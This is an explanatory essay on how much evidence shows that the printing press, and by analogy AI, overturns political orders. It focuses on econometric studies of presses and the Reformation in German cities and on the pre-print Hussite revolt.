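# How much evidence supports the claim that information technologies overturn political order

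## What it would mean for a technology to overturn a political order

Information technologies are the tools people use to copy, send and find information, such as the printing press, the telegraph, radio, the mobile internet and now artificial intelligence (AI). Historians and social scientists have long argued about how these tools affect governments. The example they use most often is printing with movable type, which Johannes Gutenberg developed in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther began the protest that grew into the Reformation and split the western Church. Over the next century and a half, Europe fought a series of religious wars, including the Thirty Years' War, and the English fought a civil war and beheaded their king.

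Many people who expect AI to destabilize states reason from that sequence. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), assumes that widely available AI will be at least as destabilizing as the press was. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the same precedent to argue that people will organize against AI rather than submit to it quietly, though he means it as an aid to thought and does not expect history to repeat itself. Others are more optimistic and say AI will lift humanity as print supposedly did. Specialists have begun to object to this version, including the book historian Drimmer (2025), who argues in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* that it treats a slogan as history. Whether the press had these effects depends on what counts as overturning an order, and on what it takes to say that a technology was the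 cause.

### Which outcomes count

A political order consists of the institutions that hold and transfer power in a territory, together with the public acceptance that sustains them. Quite different kinds of trouble can befall one, and writers on technology often run them together. From mildest to most severe:

| Outcome | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trust | What people think of officials and institutions | Fewer citizens tell pollsters that they trust parliament |
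| Protest | People act openly against those in power | Hong Kong, 2019 |
| Lost election | Voters turn against the incumbents, as the rules allow | An ordinary defeat at the polls |
| Change of government | Other people hold office under the same rules | Egypt, 1981: Hosni Mubarak succeeds the murdered Anwar Sadat |
| Regime breakdown | The rules for choosing and keeping leaders | Iran, 1979: clerics replace the Shah's monarchy |
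| State collapse | No institution governs the territory any longer | Somalia after 1991 |

The most important distinction is between a change of government and a regime breakdown. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) defines a regime as the formal and informal rules essential for selecting leaders and keeping them in power. It uses that definition to date the beginning and end of more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and colonies between 1789 and 2016. Neither an incumbent's defeat in a free election nor a lowering of the voting age from 20 to 18 counts as a breakdown. Extending the vote from men to all adults does count, so a breakdown can be peaceful and even welcome.

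Researchers disagree about what counts as the end of a regime, and their counts differ greatly as a result. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one continuous monarchy, while Djuve and colleagues split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. Over the country-years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes, democratic and autocratic together, and Djuve and colleagues count 925. Anyone who claims that a technology made breakdowns more common should therefore specify which definition of breakdown they are using.

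Substituting one outcome for another is a more serious error. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to regime change, according to Geddes and colleagues, so a researcher who counts fallen dictators as fallen regimes will make autocracies look far more fragile than they are. They give an example of how such a substitution can reverse a finding. Adam Przeworski and his coauthors had concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. But their data recorded only the moment when a country stopped being a dictatorship, so a junta toppled by another junta counted as survival. They had actually found that crises do not raise the odds of democratization. Readers would make the same mistake if they took a study of how radio or smartphones affect votes or protests as evidence about regimes.

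The amount of violence does not match the ranking either. *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff 2019), the codebook of a long-running American research project on political instability, counts revolutionary wars (75 episodes from 1955 to 2018) separately from adverse regime changes (136). A revolutionary war must have at least 1,000 people mobilized on each side and at least 1,000 deaths, with more than 100 of them in a single year. Most of the mass movements that brought down the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 and 1990 did not meet that threshold. In China, the government killed protesters in 1989 and the regime survived. So the claims that print led to civil wars and that print brought down the old order could each be true without the other.

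How much a finding about protest matters also depends on how regimes usually end. In *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, a short article from early 2020, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig attribute roughly half of all breakdowns to coups and foreign interventions and only 5 percent to popular revolts. A technology that does no more than bring people into the streets would then be promoting a process that has brought down few regimes. The 5 percent figure probably understates what crowds can do, because the coders assign each breakdown to its single most important process, even when a revolt weakens a regime and the army then removes it.

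### Four things "caused" can mean

If a regime breaks down some decades after a new technology arrives, someone who blames the technology might mean that it was necessary, so the breakdown would not have happened without it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, makes a claim of this kind, that Luther's Ninety-five Theses would probably have remained a local protest without the press. What would refute such a claim depends on how general it is. A revolt that spread just as far in a land without presses would disprove the claim that large revolts need print, but Luther's might still have needed it.

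A much stronger claim is that the technology was sufficient, meaning that the political order breaks down wherever the technology arrives. Few scholars say this outright, though strong forms of technological determinism come close. Jedlička describes that view as holding that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. One country that adopted the printing press and kept its institutions is enough to refute the sufficiency claim.

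In most serious versions of the argument, a technology makes regime breakdown more probable. Even a large effect of this kind can be almost impossible to see in any one country. Djuve and colleagues find that between 1 and 5 percent of existing regimes broke down each year between 1880 and the First World War. If a technology raised the yearly risk from 2 percent to 3, the chance of at least one breakdown in a given country over twenty years would rise from about 33 percent to about 46. Among 100 countries, about 46 would have a breakdown, 13 more than without the technology. But historians could not say for certain which of the 46 would have had one anyway.

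The last possibility is that an upheaval was already coming and the technology changed only its timing or its form. Political scientists who study breakdown distinguish structural conditions, such as poverty, from triggers, such as a lost war or a sudden slump, which give opponents an opportunity to act. A technology might be a trigger. If it only brought breakdowns forward, a period with many of them should be followed by one with unusually few, and a study that ended after the first period would overstate the effect. A change of form can also be mistaken for an increase in upheaval. If better communications turn palace coups into street revolutions, there will be more revolutions even though the same number of regimes fall.

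Writers switch between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph. Jedlička says that inventions typically act as catalysts, and a few lines later that they can be conditions *sine qua non* in combination with other historical tendencies. In chemistry, a catalyst speeds up a reaction that could happen without it, whereas a *sine qua non* is a necessary condition. Both descriptions may be right, for different inventions or upheavals, but each requires separate evidence.

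### How comparisons go wrong

All four claims rest on a counterfactual about what would have happened without the technology if everything else had been the same. For the Reformation, this is a Europe with the same Luther, the same princes and the same quarrel over indulgences, but with scribes instead of presses. Nobody can observe that Europe, and with recent technologies it is also unclear what the counterfactual should remove. Raven, in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, quotes the historian Ada Palmer, whom people in Silicon Valley ask whether they have had six Gutenberg revolutions in a row. She counts one, the computer, and regards the internet, the cell phone, social media and generative AI as stages of it. If she is right, a counterfactual that removes AI but keeps smartphones still includes most of the revolution.

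Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in a place without the technology, so they compare places that had it with places that did not. This comparison is often misleading because of a confounder, a factor that influences both where a technology spreads and where upheaval occurs. For example, printers set up shop in rich towns, where customers had money. Those towns also had merchants bold enough to defy a bishop, so they might have broken with Rome more often than poor towns even without the press.

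Upheaval can also cause the spread or use of a technology, which is called reverse causation. For example, when fighting breaks out in a capital, people buy radios to follow the news, and a researcher who counts the sets afterwards will find the most radios where there was the most fighting.

A coincident cause is an independent cause of upheaval that is active at the same time as the technology, whether or not it influenced where the technology went. Radio was spreading through Europe during the Great Depression, which Djuve and colleagues cite as one of the large events that often propel regime changes. Where breakdowns are frequent enough, one is likely to follow soon after any new technology arrives, even without a special coincidence. Bolivia, for example, had 43 regime changes between its independence in 1825 and early 2020, and its average regime lasted about four and a half years.

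The best remedy is a natural experiment, where chance or an unrelated decision exposes some people or places to a technology and not others. For example, a hill might block a radio signal from the villages behind it. If those villages were otherwise like the ones in front, a later political difference between the two groups probably comes from the broadcasts.

Where exposure to a technology did not vary by chance, researchers look for an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts exposure and that, they assume, affects the outcome in no other way. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and they have to argue for it from history because the data alone cannot prove it. A well-known example is distance from Mainz, which the economist Jared Rubin used in his study of the Reformation. Printing spread outward from Gutenberg's workshop there, so nearer towns tended to get presses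 earlier. The assumption would fail if those towns also lay on busier trade routes and merchants spread Protestant ideas along them.

A technology can also affect places or people that do not have it, which is called spillover. For example, a preacher might read a pamphlet in a town with a press and repeat its argument from the pulpit in a town without one. Spillovers can cross borders, where they are hard to distinguish from separate causes that happen to coincide. In 1848 about a fifth of the world's recorded regimes broke down, and those of France, Austria, Prussia, Denmark and Hungary all fell within a few months. Djuve and colleagues note that protest movements learn from each other, but also that protests can break out in several countries at once without any contact between the movements. We cannot tell from the dates alone which happened in 1848.

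### Why a gap between cities is not the whole effect of print

Spillovers undermine the most natural way of measuring print's effect, which is to compare cities that had a press with cities that didn't. Suppose a lottery gives presses to 40 of 100 cities, so that confounders don't bias the comparison. By some later date, 60 percent of the cities with a press (24) and 30 percent of those without one (18) have turned Protestant, for a total of 42. The 30-point gap is the relative effect, the difference in outcome between more and less exposed places.

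People who ask whether print made the Reformation want to know its aggregate effect, which is the difference between how many cities became Protestant and how many would have if no press had existed anywhere. The 30 percent rate in cities without a press is not a good estimate of the rate in a world without print, because people in those cities heard preachers who had read pamphlets.

A little algebra shows how much this leaves open. Let *b* be the percentage of cities that would have turned with no press anywhere, *s* the percentage points that spillover added in every city, and *d* the further points that came from having a press of one's own. Then *b* + *s* = 30 in the cities without a press, and *b* + *s* + *d* = 60 in the cities with one, so *d* = 30. Across all 100 cities, 40 percent of which have a press, the aggregate effect is *s* + 0.4*d*, or *s* + 12 points. The comparison fixes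 *d*, but it fixes only the sum of *b* and *s*, so the same observed figures fit all of these worlds:

| Would have turned with no press anywhere (*b*) | Spillover (*s*) | Cities turned without print | Net addition from print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| 5% | +25 | 5 | 37 |
| 42% | −12 | 42 | 0 |

The last row describes a world in which the most persuasive preachers moved to cities where they could publish, leaving other cities short of good preachers. Without presses, these preachers would have spread out evenly and won over just as many cities. Print would have changed where the Reformation happened but not how large it was.

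A lottery or a good instrument would deal with confounders but leave *s* unknown. A researcher can learn something about *s* by comparing cities near a press but without their own to cities far from any press. This works only if some of the distant cities were so remote that no printed argument reached them, even secondhand. It is not clear that any were, since many preachers and merchants traveled around Europe.

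## Printing presses and the Reformation in German-speaking cities

Researchers have come closest to measuring the political effects of the printing press in the German lands of the sixteenth century. The Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation covering most of German-speaking Europe, contained hundreds of principalities and self-governing towns, whose rulers each decided whether to break with Rome. Only some of the towns had presses, so economists can compare those that did with those that did not. Historians have argued for much longer about how much the Reformation depended on printing. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016), a survey of the statistical research, quotes the historian Bernd Moeller's summary of one side: "No printing, no Reformation." On the other side, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in a classic history of the book, called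 it ridiculous to treat the Reformation as the child of the press.

A city could turn Protestant without a regime breakdown. In Strasbourg and Ulm, the city councils themselves brought in the reforming preachers and went on governing. But the Church lost its place in the political order. The clergy's legal privileges ended, and the city usually confiscated or destroyed Church property.

### How a pamphlet traveled

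Luther at first circulated his Ninety-five Theses privately, but printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon issued their own editions. Between 1517 and 1520 he wrote 30 works, which sold more than 300,000 copies. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, explains how they spread. A typical pamphlet ran to about eight pages, so it was cheap and easy to hide. Because overland transport was expensive and no copyright law prevented reprinting, printers rarely shipped bundles of pamphlets to distant towns. Printers in those towns instead reprinted them from a single copy. People in or near a town with a press therefore had much better access to cheap Protestant writing than people elsewhere.

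Most townspeople could not read, but printed works still reached them. Reformers wrote pamphlets to be read aloud in public and published single sheets with insulting pictures of the pope. Peddlers called out the sheets' titles to attract buyers. The most important readers were probably preachers. In most cities the Reformation began with a few educated priests and scholars, many of whom already had a pulpit from which to repeat what they had read.

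If this account is right, cities that printed religious pamphlets should have turned Protestant more often, especially in the early years. Rubin found a weak pattern like this. Among German-speaking cities, 43 percent of those that printed religious pamphlets between 1517 and 1530 were Protestant by 1530, compared with 30 percent of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For pamphlets printed in later decades, the gap was 6 points in 1560 and less than 1 point in 1600. Augsburg was still Catholic in 1530, although it printed 123 of the pamphlets in the surviving collection Rubin used, nearly twice as many as any other city. Cologne, one of the largest printing centers in Germany, and Mainz, where Gutenberg had invented the press, stayed Catholic throughout.

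### Rubin's estimates

Rubin's main analysis uses presses rather than pamphlets. He gathered data on 756 cities in central and western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500, and recorded whether each was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. The simplest comparison goes against the theory, since 30 percent of the cities with an early press were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35 percent of the cities without one.

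This comparison is not very informative because printers went where the customers were, which meant large cities, university towns and the seats of bishops. The data also include Italy, where printing had expanded quickly and every city stayed Catholic. Among the 16 German-speaking cities with at least 15,000 people, 9 of the 12 with a press had turned Protestant by 1600, as had 2 of the 4 without, but four cities are too few to support a firm conclusion.

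To compare similar cities, Rubin adjusted for population, access to water, membership of the Hanseatic League of trading towns, and nearness to other markets. He also adjusted for whether a city had a university or a bishop, whether it was a Free Imperial City (subject only to the emperor), and how far it was from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli were based. He allowed each region its own baseline, which excludes regions where every city made the same choice and leaves between 200 and 361 cities, depending on the date.

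With these controls, cities with a press by 1500 were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. The estimate for 1530 was practically zero. Rubin points out that this pattern is the opposite of what the pamphlet story predicts, since the press should have mattered most when Luther's ideas were new.

He suspected that the regressions still omitted an important confounder, the share of people who could read before printing arrived, which no source records city by city. Literate towns attracted printers, but many of the literate were churchmen with good reasons to resist Luther. If so, cities with presses were less receptive to the Reformation than their size and status would suggest, and a simple regression would understate the press's effect.

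Rubin's solution was to use distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. The first printers were Gutenberg's assistants and business partners, and for some time very few people outside this circle knew which mixture of metals made durable type, so distance mattered. By Rubin's estimates, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 13 percentage points, other things equal. He then looked at whether the part of printing that distance predicts was related to religion. The results were far larger:

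| | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | 200 | 361 | 316 |
| Effect of a press, controls only (points) | 0.1 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Approximate 95% range | −18 to 18 | 0 to 19 | 5 to 17 |
| Effect of a press, Mainz instrument (points) | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |
| Approximate 95% range | 33 to 71 | 19 to 68 | 1 to 56 |

(The ranges follow from the standard errors that Rubin reports.)

The effect is now largest in 1530 and shrinks afterwards, as the theory predicts. Rubin attributes the decline to the spread of presses to more cities, to politics, and to the Counter-Reformation, the Catholic Church's organized response from the 1540s onward. The analyses for the three dates cover different sets of cities, which alone could have produced a decline, but he got broadly similar results when he reran the later years using only the cities from the 1530 analysis.

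### Why the instrument changes the answer so much

Rubin's estimate of how much a press raised a city's chance of turning Protestant goes from 0 to 52 percentage points when the method changes. He argues that Church influence had been hiding the effect of the press. His own regressions give this some support, since a bishop's seat raised a city's chance of having a press by 18 to 28 points and lowered its chance of turning Protestant. However, he had already controlled for bishops and universities, so a great deal of bias would have to come from churchmen or literacy that these two measures fail to capture.

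Another possibility is that both estimates are right but describe different cities. Using distance from Mainz as an instrument can only measure the effect of a press in cities where distance affected whether they had one. Nuremberg would probably have attracted a printer at almost any distance. Rubin notes that nearness to Mainz mattered most for small towns, so his larger estimates mainly describe them. A press might have changed more in a small town with few other sources of news than in a large trading city. If this explanation is right, the 52 points would not apply to every city with a press.

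The third possibility is that distance from Mainz affected religion in some way that had nothing to do with printing. Even a small effect of this kind would matter, because of how the method works. In a simplified linear version, the instrumental estimate is a ratio:

effect of a press = (change in the chance of being Protestant when distance doubles) ÷ (change in the chance of having a press when distance doubles)

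For 1600, the denominator is about 13 points and the estimate is 28.7, so the numerator must be about 3.8 points. The estimate therefore depends on cities being about 3.8 points less likely to be Protestant each time their distance from Mainz doubles. If 1 of those points came from trade routes or politics rather than presses, the estimate would fall by nearly 8 points, because dividing by 0.13 magnifies any error in the numerator nearly eightfold.

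It is unclear whether the instrument was needed for 1600. A standard test gives clear evidence that the simpler regression was biased for 1530 and 1560, but not for 1600, when the simpler estimate of 11 points lies well inside the range around the instrumented estimate of 28.7.

The headline figure also differs between versions of the research. The summary of the 2012 draft led with the 52.1-point estimate for 1530. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), the published article, reports in its summary that cities with a press were "at minimum" 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. If that figure is the 2012 draft's 28.7 rounded up, it is a central estimate with a range that reaches almost to zero, and a minimum only in the sense that the estimates for earlier dates were higher.

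### Did Mainz matter for other reasons?

The exclusion restriction requires that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. Rubin defends this assumption by checking whether cities near Mainz differed from distant ones in ways unrelated to the press. After adjusting for his other variables, he finds that distance from Mainz does not predict whether a city was a Free Imperial City, had a bishop, lay on water, belonged to the Hanseatic League or was close to Wittenberg. It also does not predict how fast the city grew in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini 2019) uses the same instrument and adds that Mainz was not important enough for being near it to matter in itself.

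These checks are useful, but they cover only what Rubin could measure. The growth checks use just 192 and 135 cities, and a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a modest relationship. Given the arithmetic above, a modest relationship could seriously weaken the finding.

The claim that Mainz was unimportant to religion is also doubtful. Its archbishop was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor. In 1517 the archbishop was Albrecht of Brandenburg, who sponsored the sale of indulgences that Luther attacked, and Luther sent him the Theses. If the archbishop's influence kept nearby towns Catholic, Rubin's method would understate the effect of the press. Trade could have made it overstate the effect, because the Rhine carried merchants as well as printers. Becker, Hsiao and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplex network ties and the spatial diffusion of radical innovations*,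 find that trade routes helped spread the Reformation. Rubin's controls for water and markets remove part of this problem, but probably not all of it.

Jeremy Edwards, in the appendix to *Did Protestantism Promote Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?*, objects more generally that any measure of distance is likely to be related to regional differences that the researcher has left out. He is discussing distance from Wittenberg, which other economists had used as an instrument for Protestantism in nineteenth-century Prussia. The differences there included the power of landlords, which varied greatly from province to province. His remedy is to compare places only within the same small district. Rubin did something similar with the Imperial Circles, the administrative regions of the Empire, but there were only about ten of them and each contained many lordships. Edwards does not extend his objection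 to Mainz, and in one of his own checks he accepts distance from Mainz as a fair indicator of early printing.

### Neighbors that resemble each other

Even if the instrument is valid, the ranges in the table may be too narrow. The economist Morgan Kelly has argued since 2019 that much research of this type exaggerates its precision, because nearby places resemble each other. Kelly's paper *The standard errors of persistence* describes the pattern as high values beside high and low beside low. If ten neighboring towns share a dialect, a ruler and a market, their ten choices of religion are closer to one observation than to ten, and a statistical method that counts them as ten will produce ranges that are far too narrow.

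Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, use invented data to show how often similarities between neighboring towns can make unrelated values look related. They scattered 250 towns over a square and gave each town two unrelated values. The only realistic feature was that neighboring towns had similar values. They tested for a relationship many times without correcting for geography. In a reliable test, about 5 percent of the runs would produce a *t* statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) above 2, the usual threshold for significance. Instead, 38 percent of the runs did, and 8 percent produced one above 4.

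They then examined 30 well-known studies that link conditions in the distant past to the present. After they corrected for geographic trends and for similarities between neighboring places, only 2 of the 30 main results remained statistically significant at the usual level. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly had earlier applied simpler checks to 25 studies and found that the effects typically fell by more than half.

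Rubin's study is not among the 30. It covers decades rather than centuries, and it controls for region and for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, which many of the criticized studies did not do. But the problem still seems likely to affect it, since Rubin's own map shows Protestant cities bunched together. Dividing his estimates by their standard errors gives a *t* statistic of 5.4 for 1530, 3.5 for 1560 and just over 2 for 1600. Rubin tried to correct for the resemblance between neighbors by grouping cities in the same territory. But he counted every independent city as its own territory, which left 166 groups for 361 cities, or about two cities in each. Conley and Kelly warn against using many small groups, because neighboring groups still resemble each other, and they usually use about four large ones. With such a correction, the estimate for 1600 might well lose significance, while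 the one for 1530 is less likely to. The press could still have had an effect even if an estimate lost significance, but the data from these cities would not be enough to measure its size.

The 1600 result has another weakness, which Rubin reports in a footnote. His preferred method, chosen for its simplicity and transparency, treats having a press as a continuous quantity, although a city either had one or did not. A bivariate probit instead models the press and Protestantism together as yes-or-no outcomes that may share hidden causes. Rubin describes its results as broadly similar but statistically weaker. For 1600, however, the estimated effect of the press is negative, though not significantly so. This is no reason to think that presses kept cities Catholic, and the bivariate probit has strong assumptions of its own. But 1600 is the date in the published article's summary, and a reasonable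 change of method reverses the sign of the result for that date. The evidence that cities with early presses turned Protestant sooner is stronger than the evidence that they were more Protestant in the end.

### Competition between printers

If print influenced the Reformation, its effect may have depended on how many printers a city had. A printer with a local monopoly usually had much to lose by offending the authorities, whereas one with rivals needed something that would sell, as Luther's writings did. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold tested this idea in 191 German-speaking cities. According to a survey by Becker and colleagues, they used thousands of German books and pamphlets from 1454 to 1600 in a 2015 version of the study, and classified each writer as Protestant or Catholic from the text. Cities where more printers had competed before the Reformation were more likely to adopt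 it, and the relationship was especially strong in cities ruled by princes. Dittmar and Seabold think competition made less difference in the free cities because ideas circulated fairly freely there anyway.

This kind of correlation could be due to a confounder, since a lively and open-minded city might attract both several printers and Protestant preachers. In the 2019 version, Dittmar and Seabold therefore used the deaths of printers, which disturb the local market at times unrelated to the citizens' religious opinions. This comes closer to a natural experiment than counting workshops does. It also doesn't rely on distance from Mainz, so it is a valuable independent check on whether printing mattered. But their question differs from Rubin's. They compared only cities that had printers, so their results can show what a more competitive printing trade did, but not what would have happened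 with no printing at all.

### Students, princes, sultans and clocks

Print was one of several factors that helped spread the Reformation, and some of the others were at least as strongly associated with whether a city became Protestant. In Rubin's regression with controls only, cities with a press were about 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Free Imperial Cities were 29 points more likely to be Protestant, and cities twice as far from Wittenberg were about 27 points less likely.

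Nearness to Wittenberg mattered partly because students came home with Luther's ideas and with friends who shared them. Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff studied 457 cities and counted how many of their young men enrolled between 1517 and 1522 at Wittenberg or Basel, the two universities most associated with reform. According to Becker and colleagues' summary of the results, a city that sent about 2.7 times as many students for its size had nearly triple the odds of later adopting the Reformation, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to nearly 75 percent. Similar ties to the orthodox universities of Cologne and Louvain reduced the odds by 41 percent. Part of the link between enrollment and reform is probably reverse causation, because by 1520 families knew Wittenberg was Luther's university, and towns already drawn to him would have sent more students there.

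Becker, Hsiao and colleagues reconstruct Luther's network from his letters, his visits and his students. They find that these personal ties, combined with the spread of ideas along trade routes, helped turn a regional movement into a general rebellion. In a short account of the same research, Becker and Rubin stress that several channels can reinforce each other even when none would be enough alone. A letter from Luther might persuade a preacher, and a pamphlet would then give him something to read to his congregation. Asking what percentage of the conversion was due to print makes little sense in such a case, because the conversion might not have happened without both the letter and the pamphlet.

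The decision to adopt Protestantism often belonged to a prince, and some princes rejected or imposed it against their subjects' wishes. Breaking with Rome was dangerous because the emperor was a Catholic Habsburg, but it became less so once neighboring rulers had done it. Davide Cantoni studied 370 territories and cities and, according to Becker and colleagues, found that an increase of one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) in the share of neighboring princes who had converted made a ruler 17 percentage points more likely to convert. Princes were therefore another route for spillover, since a press that helped to convert one prince's town could also have helped to convert a neighboring prince.

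Murat Iyigun's explanation concerns the whole Empire. In the 1520s the armies of the Ottoman sultan Suleiman reached Vienna, and the emperor needed troops and the cooperation of Protestant princes to hold them off. Using records of European wars from 1451 to 1650, Iyigun found that Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by 25 percent, as Becker and colleagues report. On this view, Protestants survived their first decades partly because their enemies were busy elsewhere. The Ottoman threat helps explain why Luther's movement escaped the fate of earlier ones, but it does little to explain why Ulm turned Protestant and Cologne did not, so it is not a serious confounder in Rubin's comparison. It was still a coincident cause of the Reformation as a whole, and comparing cities within the Empire cannot show how much it contributed, because it affected nearly all of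 them at once.

Mechanical clocks seem a less likely cause, but Boerner and colleagues include them because clockmakers and early printers needed similar skills. About 60 percent of medieval and Renaissance clockmakers were smiths of some kind, and Gutenberg was a goldsmith. A public clock was not very expensive (Duisburg paid 10 gulden for its first one in 1401, when a new roof for the church tower cost 60), but building one took skill, so early clocks indicate which towns had skilled metalworkers. Those towns might also have been more open to new religious ideas, in which case the skills, not the presses, would explain the difference between cities.

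Boerner and colleagues found that towns with an early clock were about 16 percentage points more likely to get a press. They attribute about 8 points of the press's estimated effect to the earlier presence of a clock. They found no statistically clear direct effect of clocks on religion, which is mildly reassuring about the press, since a strong direct effect would have suggested that skills were a confounder. The published version, *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021), also concludes that clocks affected religion mostly through the press. Their instrument for clocks is a town's past experience of solar eclipses, on the theory that eclipses encouraged people to build astronomical devices, but eclipses could plausibly have affected religious feeling directly too.

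In the 2019 version, they also separated Lutheranism from Calvinism. Towns with a press were 29 percentage points more likely to be Lutheran by 1530 and 67 points more likely to be Calvinist by 1600. The first figure is only slightly more than half of Rubin's earlier estimate for Protestantism at the same date, even though both estimates use distance from Mainz. The direction of the early effect therefore seems better established than its size.

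### What the Reformation did to printing

Print influenced the Reformation, but the Reformation also changed what people printed, and a researcher who ignores this second effect will credit the press with too much. Before Luther's protest in 1517, most books were in Latin. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) finds that only 33 percent of works from the preceding decade were in German or another everyday language. The paper uses a catalogue of all known titles from the first two centuries of European printing to compare cities that became Protestant during the sixteenth century with cities that stayed Catholic, before and after the protest.

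Until 1517, printing followed the same path in the cities that later became Protestant and those that remained Catholic. In the next decade, religious printing in everyday languages grew more in the Protestant cities, by an amount equal to 50 percent of its earlier level. Nonreligious works also diverged, but by less, averaging 26 percent over three decades. Latin printing did not diverge, so the gap did not simply reflect printers doing better in Protestant cities. Catholic cities eventually printed more in German too, and those close to a Protestant city did so sooner, presumably because they had to compete for the same readers.

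If German cities that printed more pamphlets in the 1520s were also more likely to be Protestant, that would partly reflect demand, because readers in Protestant cities would have wanted Protestant pamphlets even if no pamphlet had ever converted anybody. Rubin's comparison of pamphlet-producing cities has this problem. His main analysis avoids it by counting only presses set up by 1500, seventeen years before Luther's Theses, but this makes his measure slightly out of date. Wittenberg, Luther's own city, counts as a city without a press because it got its first one in 1502, even though it went on to print an enormous quantity of his writing.

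### Where the Reformation took hold, and whether it would have happened

All of this evidence compares cities that had an early press with cities that did not. It gives fairly good reason to believe that, within the German lands, an early press made a city more likely to turn Protestant in the first decades after 1517, perhaps by a large margin. It can't be used to estimate how many cities would have turned Protestant if Gutenberg had never built a press. Of the 256 cities in Rubin's data that were Protestant in 1600, 203 had no press in 1500. Some of those were in England and Scandinavia, where the crown decided for everyone, but many were German towns.

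Towns that adopted the Reformation without a press of their own may not have needed print, because they had preachers, returning students, a grievance against the clergy and a prince who wanted Church land. If so, the Reformation would have gone ahead without the press, in somewhat different places. But print may also have reached these towns secondhand, in which case the Reformation might have ended as a quarrel among Saxon theologians without it. Rubin's estimates fit both explanations equally well. Religious revolts that predate printing, such as that of the Hussites in Bohemia, are better evidence on this point.

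## Revolts without printing, and printing without revolts

Comparing whole societies reduces a problem with comparing German cities, where printed arguments could spread from one city to another. But there are few societies to compare, and they differ in language, religion and government as well as in printing. Still, some had a great religious revolt before they had presses, and others printed for centuries without such a revolt.

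### Why the missing cases matter

People who argue that print causes upheaval usually start from the Reformation and work backward to the press. To see what can go wrong, imagine 100 societies, 40 of which print, and suppose that a quarter of them suffer a major upheaval whether they print or not:

| | Upheaval | No upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | 10 | 30 |
| No printing | 15 | 45 |

In this example, printing makes no difference to the risk of upheaval, which is 25 percent with or without it. But a writer who collects only cases with both printing and upheaval will have ten examples and no counterexamples. The 15 upheavals without printing would show that printing is not necessary for upheaval, and the 30 quiet societies with printing would show that it is not sufficient. Comparing the two risks requires counting all four groups, including the quiet societies without printing.

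This mistake is common even among careful scholars. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. One was Theda Skocpol's theory, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign pressure helps cause social revolutions. Geddes found several Latin American countries that lost wars and had no revolution afterwards.

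*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on qualitative research, argues that selection bias matters even to scholars who don't care whether their findings generalize. That includes a historian who wants to explain only Luther's revolt. Any judgment about what the press did for Luther draws on some belief about what presses usually do, and that belief can only be checked against other cases.

### The Hussites

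Jan Hus, a Czech priest who taught at the university of Prague, denounced the sale of indulgences in 1412, more than a century before Luther. In July 1415 the Council of Constance, a general assembly of the Church, had him burned as a heretic. *Kingdom of Heretics, or, Against All*, a chapter in a history of the Czechs, describes what followed. Bohemian nobles sent the council a protest with 452 seals. In July 1419 a crowd in Prague threw anti-Hussite town councillors out of a window, and King Wenceslas IV died about two weeks later. The Hussites refused to accept his heir, his half-brother Sigismund, who had promised Hus safe passage to Constance. The pope proclaimed a crusade against them in 1420. Hussite armies, which used wagons as movable forts, defeated it and every later crusade up to 1431.

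The Hussites gained a great deal. In 1421 a diet, or parliament, declared Sigismund's coronation invalid and elected a commission of twenty nobles and townsmen to govern. The Church settled in 1436, conceding that lay people in Bohemia and neighboring Moravia could receive wine as well as bread at communion, the Hussites' best-known demand. Western Christendom had never before recognized a separate confession within itself. Sigismund got his throne, but the Church in Bohemia lost four-fifths of its property, and the clergy ceased to be one of the kingdom's political estates. If a regime consists of the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, Bohemia's regime broke down, unlike those of Strasbourg and Ulm when they turned Protestant a century later.

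The settlement lasted a long time, though it was never secure. In 1458 the estates elected a Hussite nobleman, Jiří of Poděbrady, as king. Pope Pius II declared the agreement of 1436 void in 1462, and another crusade overran much of Moravia without dislodging Jiří from Bohemia. In 1485 Catholics and moderate Hussites agreed to tolerate each other. By then, about 70 percent of the kingdom's people belonged to the Hussite church. That church survived until the 1620s, when the Catholic Habsburgs crushed a Bohemian revolt and outlawed rival worship. The first press in the Bohemian lands opened in 1468, in Catholic Plzeň, more than thirty years after the Hussites had fought their main wars and won recognition.

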